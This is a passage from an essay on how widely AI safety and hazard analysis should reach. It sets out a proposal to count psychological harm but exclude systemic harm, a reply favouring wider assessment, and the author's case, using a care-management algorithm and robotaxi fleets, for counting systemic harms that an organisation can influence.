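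Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, propose a narrower extension. They would add psychological harm to the physical harm that safety engineers already consider, partly because of the evidence and debate about social media. A passenger's terror in a stalled taxi surrounded by a hostile crowd would then count as a harm. They would leave out systemic harm, such as the way AI can reinforce inequality, because they think current safety methods cannot deal with it.

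Supporters of wider assessment reply that a narrow analysis can miss the most important causes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends that policymakers start from a harm and map all the technical and organisational parts that contribute to it. But it would make organisations that deploy AI responsible for assessing only their own uses of it, not systemic risks. This limit is consistent with some of Fearnley and colleagues' doubts about what one organisation can do.

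Excluding systemic harm altogether would be a mistake, as the care-management algorithm shows. A hospital could not remove all the reasons why Black patients received less care, but it could control whether the programme passed over sicker patients in favour of healthier ones, and it had the records to check. This fits Leveson and Thomas's definitions, under which a loss may depend partly on conditions outside the designers' control, but a hazard must be something they can influence. By the same test, a taxi company should include the empty miles its own cars drive in its hazard analysis, while a regulator with authority over all the fleets is better placed to assess their combined effect on bus services.
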